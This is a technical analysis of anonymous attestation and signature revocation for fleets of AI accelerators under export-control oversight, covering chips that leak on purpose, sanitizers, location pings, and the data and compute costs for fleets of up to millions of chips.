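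With f, the attacker could recognise all the chip's signatures, and the owner would see no match on any list. A long revocation list could make such leaks worse. The chip draws new random numbers and computes new responses for each entry, so a flaw in that code would give an attacker n chances per signature.

### Chips that leak on purpose

A manufacturer, or someone who tampers with its products, could also build in the leak. Faonio and colleagues note that the signer is usually a small piece of hardware with closed firmware, whose owner can see only its inputs and outputs. Such a chip could produce valid signatures that secretly encode its identity in values that are supposed to be random.

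A chip that shares a secret key with an attacker can hide a message in its non-revocation proofs. For each entry on the list, the chip picks new values of r until the hash of C under that key starts with the bit it wants to send, which takes two attempts on average. With 20 entries, one signature carries 20 bits, enough to give each of a million chips its own number. To anyone without the key, the values look random.

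Faonio and colleagues describe other methods that do not use the randomness in a signature. The chip could come with a fixed secret that the attacker knows, or join the group honestly and switch to a fixed secret later. It could also leak its real secret key, which would let the attacker sign in its name and frame the owner.

Their defence is a second device, the sanitizer, between the chip and the outside world. It has three tasks:

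- When the chip joins the group, the sanitizer contributes randomness to the chip's secret, so the manufacturer cannot fix it in advance.
- With each signature, the chip sends an additional proof that it still uses the secret from joining. The sanitizer checks this proof and removes it.
- The sanitizer then re-randomises the signature, which destroys any message hidden in the chip's random choices.

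Ordinary EPID signatures do not allow the last step. They rely on a Fiat–Shamir hash of all the values in the proof, so changing any value makes the signature invalid, and only someone who knows f could repair it. Faonio and colleagues use a different kind of proof that anyone can re-randomise. By their count, their signature contains 28 + 2n group elements for a list of n entries, compared with 8 + 5n in the 2010 version of EPID, so theirs is shorter once the list has seven or more entries.

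The sanitizer holds no secrets, so an attacker who reads its memory learns only public information. It can run on a phone, on the chip's host computer or on a company's firewall. An earlier approach by Camenisch and others splits the signing key between a TPM and its host, so the two must exchange messages for every signature. Splitting the key also makes little sense for SGX, where the same manufacturer puts the protected environment and the main processor on one piece of silicon.

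The owner now has to trust the sanitizer for anonymity. The sanitizer handles the signature last, so a malicious one could add a hidden message even if the chip is honest, but it can't forge the chip's signatures or frame the chip. In the full version of the paper, Faonio and colleagues suggest passing signatures through several sanitizers in turn, so that one with good randomness is enough to destroy whatever the chip has hidden. The last sanitizer could still add its own message, and the conference version leaves spreading trust among several parties to future work.

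## What the mechanism would cost on fleets of AI accelerators

AI accelerators already attest, but each chip has its own certificate. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the procedure for the H100, a GPU that companies use to train and run large models. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses on each chip, destroys all other copies and signs a certificate for the matching public key. At each full reset, the chip generates a separate attestation key and certifies it with the identity key. To attest, the chip signs measurements of its hardware and firmware together with a nonce, and the verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA.

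NVIDIA intends its Remote Attestation Service to be the main way to check these signatures. NVIDIA tells users that the service collects their IP addresses and the certificates that "uniquely identify your GPU".

Revocation also works in the ordinary way, so revoking one GPU's certificate does not require other GPUs to prove anything extra. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a server that reports the current status of any device's identity certificate. If the check finds a revoked certificate, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it.

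Other manufacturers' systems look similar. Google builds a security component called Caliptra into processors, including GPUs and its own TPU accelerators, to give each one a unique identity and an attestation key. It also requires TPU servers to attest before they can join its private AI service. AMD says its MI350 accelerators verify their authenticity with DICE, a standard for deriving a device's keys from a secret in its hardware. According to IETF documentation, each attestation certificate for AMD's server CPUs belongs to one specific physical processor. None of these companies describes its accelerator attestation as anonymous.

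### What oversight proposals ask for

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the proposals in the governance literature since 2022 into 20 mechanisms. They include a registry with a unique identifier for each chip, location checks, and licences that a chip must renew to keep working. None of the 20 is anonymous attestation or revocation by signature.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, also focuses on location. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would allow inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. Rehman reports in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that Congress is negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence bill and that the Commerce Department would choose among the options.

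None of these measures uses a signature revocation list. The figures below are therefore calculations for a hypothetical system in which accelerators attest with EPID to an overseer, such as a regulator or treaty body.

### What would make a signature suspicious

Brickell and Li expected few list entries because a stolen computer is still genuine hardware. But an overseer enforcing export controls wants to exclude genuine chips that are in the wrong place, so every diverted chip might need an entry, even if nobody has extracted its key. If the key is still inside the chip, the overseer could rely on the chip's self-check instead of requiring proofs, but a smuggler who had extracted the key could falsify the result.

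Some entries on the revocation list would come from seized or smuggled clusters. Suppose investigators raid a broker and find server logs from a second site that they cannot reach. The logs contain attestations that the chips there sent to the overseer. To add one of these attestations to the list, the manager needs the complete signature, the message it covers and evidence linking both to the second site. The nonce can provide that link, because the overseer's records show when and over which connection it was sent.

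An IP address alone is weaker evidence because thousands of chips can share one connection, and listing every signature that came through it would revoke legitimate chips along with diverted ones. Chips that investigators have seized are easier to revoke, since each can sign a fresh message for the list. But a seized chip needs an entry only if someone may have copied its key.

A false location claim is harder to establish. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on locating rented GPUs, gives the greatest possible distance as half the round-trip time multiplied by the signal's speed. At 200 km per millisecond, roughly the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply within 2 milliseconds puts the responder within 200 km of the server.

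If a chip supposedly in Malaysia answers a server in Shenzhen within 2 milliseconds, it is not in Malaysia. A slow reply proves little, because whoever controls the host computer can add delay. A careful smuggler would do this, so an inspection is more likely than a timing test to expose a false location.

The anonymous signature is too slow to serve as the timed reply. At Brickell and Li's upper limit of 20 milliseconds, signing would add 2,000 km to the possible distance, and proofs for 1,000 list entries would add as much as ten seconds. The chip would instead have to answer the ping with a fast, short-lived key and sign that key anonymously. The overseer would need to keep both the reply and the signature, since the signature is evidence of a false location only if it covers the key used in the reply.

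Even then, the manager could revoke the wrong chip, because a diverted machine can forward the challenge to a compliant chip elsewhere and return that chip's reply. The reply carries the compliant chip's signature, so listing it does not revoke the diverted one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes binding each reply to a physical fingerprint, a map of tiny delays between parts of the chip. This exposes the substitution, but a fingerprint that the overseer has on file also identifies the chip, so the chip is no longer anonymous.

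The third kind of evidence is one key being used to sign for many machines, such as when a thief uses an extracted key to make 500 fake accelerators look genuine. The overseer would never notice this if the signatures used random bases.

A base that changes every hour would solve this. All chips would derive it from the overseer's name and the current hour, and each chip would attest once an hour. A second signature with the same K and a different nonce would show that someone had used the key twice in that hour. Because the base changes, an honest chip that attests only once an hour reveals no more than it would with random bases.

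The overseer would still have to rule out a legitimate retry after a lost connection. And if the thief uses the key for only one fake machine and keeps the original chip switched off, no duplicate appears.

### Chips that never attest

All this evidence depends on the chip having signed something for the overseer. A smuggler can run the cluster without contacting the overseer, and if a diverted chip has never attested, the manager has no signature to list. NVIDIA describes its fleet-monitoring software as opt-in and installed by the customer, so an unwilling owner need not use it.

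The issuer could prepare for missing shipments by having each chip make one tag before it leaves the factory and storing the tag with the delivery record, as Brickell and Li suggested for identity cards. If a shipment disappeared, the manager could then add its tags to the revocation list without waiting for a suspicious signature. But this would have an effect only if the chips later tried to attest, and a smuggled cluster may never need to.

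Licensing can disable chips that stop communicating. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator. According to Ansari, each block stops the circuits it controls when its licence runs out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly proposes withholding a required approval signal from diverted chips, which would make them useless.

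An anonymous scheme could work with such licences. The overseer would renew a licence only for a chip that attested and passed the non-revocation check, so a chip that did not attest would stop working. The new licence would have to work only on the chip that had just attested, without identifying that chip.

Chips already in use are a problem for any such system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a security device fitted next to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. The overseer would first have to locate the chips through owners' reports, intelligence or whistleblowers, and smuggled chips are the least likely to be found.

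### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose 100,000 chips each attest once an hour, all in one group, against a list of 1,000 entries. In Intel's format, each entry adds 160 bytes to a signature, so each chip returns 160 KB of proofs and the fleet returns 16 GB an hour, or 384 GB a day. With the quantum-resistant scheme by Jeudy and Sanders, each signature is about 5.3 MB, so the fleet returns about 530 GB an hour, or 12.7 TB a day.

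Each chip also needs the revocation list, which is 128 KB in the classical scheme and about 26 MB in the quantum-resistant one. If the overseer sent every chip a fresh copy every hour, the quantum-resistant lists would add 2.6 TB an hour, about five times as much data as the signatures. A data centre can avoid this by downloading each version of the list once and passing it on internally.

The length of the list would depend mostly on how much smuggling the overseer discovers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. The alleged cases range from a college student's six chips to about 80,000 diverted through the server maker Supermicro.

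The table assumes one entry per smuggled chip and one attestation by each of the 100,000 chips. Signing times use Brickell and Li's upper limit of 10 milliseconds per entry.

| List length n | What it corresponds to | Signing time per chip, at most | Classical proofs, whole fleet | Quantum-resistant signatures, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The student's chips | Under 0.1 s | 96 MB | 15 GB |
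| 1,000 | The example above | 10 s | 16 GB | 530 GB |
| 10,000 | An alleged case involving a firm called Aperia | 100 s | 160 GB | 5.2 TB |
| 80,000 | The Supermicro case | 13 minutes | 1.3 TB | 41 TB |
| 466,000 | The estimate for all smuggled chips | 78 minutes | 7.5 TB | 240 TB |

In the last row, a chip could need more than an hour to answer, so it could not attest hourly. The overseer would never have a list that complete, since much smuggling goes undetected. But a diverted chip could have several entries if the manager lists signatures instead of factory tags.

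The world's fleet is much larger than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly 3% of the world total. That implies a world total equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 22 million chips attested hourly against 1,000 entries, they would return about 3.5 TB an hour with classical proofs and 117 TB an hour with quantum-resistant signatures.

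A larger fleet would probably have more revoked chips. If the share of revoked chips stays the same and they all share one list, doubling the fleet doubles both the number of attestations and the length of each, so the total work quadruples.

Smaller groups would prevent this. With 3% of the chips revoked and groups of 10,000, each list would have about 300 entries. The 100,000 chips would together return 4.8 GB an hour, and each would take about three seconds to sign. But smugglers divert whole shipments, so if the issuer groups chips by production batch, one case could add thousands of entries to a single group's list.

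### Where the limit would lie

In the 1,000-entry example, the network is unlikely to be the problem. Spread evenly over the hour, 16 GB is about 36 megabits per second for the whole fleet, and 530 GB is about 1.2 gigabits per second. If every chip attested in the same minute, the rates would be 60 times higher, so the overseer should stagger the requests.

Inside the server, the link between CPU and GPU has ample bandwidth for the signatures. Nertney puts its speed at about 4 GB per second in the H100's confidential mode, so a 5.3 MB signature crosses it in about 1.3 milliseconds.

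The chip's security processor is harder to judge because there seems to be no published figure for how fast it could do these calculations. The GPU's main processing units are very fast, but moving the work there would expose f to a much larger and more complicated part of the chip. At Brickell and Li's upper limit, signing with 1,000 entries takes ten seconds, which is less than 0.3% of an hour. A security processor 360 times slower would need the whole hour for 1,000 entries, and one only about 4.5 times slower would need it for 80,000.

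The overseer must compute about 2,000 exponentiations per signature, or about 200 million an hour for the fleet. At about 3.3 milliseconds each, this would keep about 185 processor cores busy, though a current server should need fewer. With 466,000 entries on the revocation list, the same calculation gives about 86,000 cores, which would be a large computing facility.

Storage could become expensive with quantum-resistant signatures. The overseer has to keep signatures it might want to list months later, and 12.7 TB a day adds up to 4.6 petabytes a year. In the classical scheme, it can discard the non-revocation proofs after checking them, because the manager needs only the basic signature and its message to make an entry. At 352 bytes each, the fleet's basic signatures take up less than 1 GB a day.

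Less frequent attestation reduces all these totals in proportion. NVIDIA runs the integrity checks in its Fleet Intelligence service daily or on demand, rather than hourly. With daily attestation, the 16 GB and 530 GB become daily totals, and the verifier needs about eight cores instead of 185. Even the list of 466,000 entries would be possible in theory, though each chip might spend 78 minutes a day on it.

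However, the size of each signature and the wait for it stay the same. A newly revoked chip could also keep working for up to a day, and an owner could move a chip between checks.

As a compromise, each chip could attest anonymously once a day and have the overseer certify a temporary key for hourly check-ins, which would take little computation. The overseer could then link a chip's check-ins within the day but not across days.

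The overseer could also treat each server as one device. Intel already lets customers submit evidence from up to eight GPUs in a single request, but that alone would not reduce the number of proofs, because each key would still need its own proof of non-revocation. If each server used one anonymous key to attest to all eight of its GPUs, the fleet's proofs would fall from 16 GB to 2 GB an hour, but an attacker who extracted that key could fake eight GPUs at a time.

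### When the overseer already knows the owner

A few companies own many of the accelerators in a group of millions, so a signature's anonymity set can be much smaller than the group. Epoch AI compares the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to what one laboratory, xAI, had at the time. If a signature arrives from xAI's network, its anonymity set contains only xAI's chips, however many others share the group's public key, and for an owner with one eight-GPU server the set contains only eight.

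The overseer may know who owns a chip from an IP address, a cloud contract or an export licence. Hiding the address would be difficult in a system that also checks location by ping, because routing the reply through other machines adds delay. The ping also shows roughly where the chip is, and that area may have only one large data centre.

Anonymity would still hide which of an owner's chips had signed. Without it, the overseer could follow individual chips from one job to the next, see which ones work together and estimate how often they fail. A company might reasonably regard this information as a trade secret.

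EPID with random bases would also protect people who rent chips. If a customer proved to two business partners that its model runs on genuine hardware, the partners could not tell from the proofs that they were dealing with the same machine, though the network connection might still identify it.

Anonymity may be easiest to justify under an international agreement. NVIDIA makes the chips, issues their certificates and runs the service that checks them, so it can see which of its chips attest and from where. A foreign government might not accept this for its own data centres. EPID would hide a chip's identity even from its issuer, but a government would still have to trust the manufacturer not to build in a hidden leak.

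### Why an overseer might prefer certificates

An overseer enforcing export controls often most wants to know which chip is misplaced. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET who studied ways of locating chips. He explains that location checks give investigators leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations. A chip may pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. With a certificate, investigators can look up who bought the chip and work out where it left the legal supply chain, whereas an anonymous signature shows only that some chip in the group is in the wrong place.

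Certificates also help with missing chips. In one alleged case, Epoch AI counts 50,000 chips as diverted because a company called Megaspeed had imported 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. If NVIDIA had recorded the identity of every chip it delivered and every chip it found, it could compare the two lists and revoke the missing chips without a signature from any of them. Under EPID, the issuer could not tell from the same inventory gap which tags to list, even if it had kept a tag for every chip.

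Serial numbers printed on equipment do not reliably identify it. Allen's *Written Testimony* cites a report by The Information that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. They could not have copied a private key fused into a chip the same way. An inspector who asked each GPU to sign a nonce would have noticed the substitution.

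A signature with a 384-bit key like the H100's also requires much less data and computation than a proof of non-revocation against a signature-based list. It takes 96 bytes plus the certificates, however many chips have been revoked. The verifier looks up one certificate's status, and revoking 466,000 chips adds no work for the remaining chips.

An operator could combine the two by giving each chip both kinds of key. The chip would use its certificate with the overseer and sign anonymously for customers and business partners, who have less need to know which chip they are dealing with. Only the anonymous key would then need the signature revocation list. That list could stay short if it covered only suspected key extractions and left diverted chips to the certificate system.
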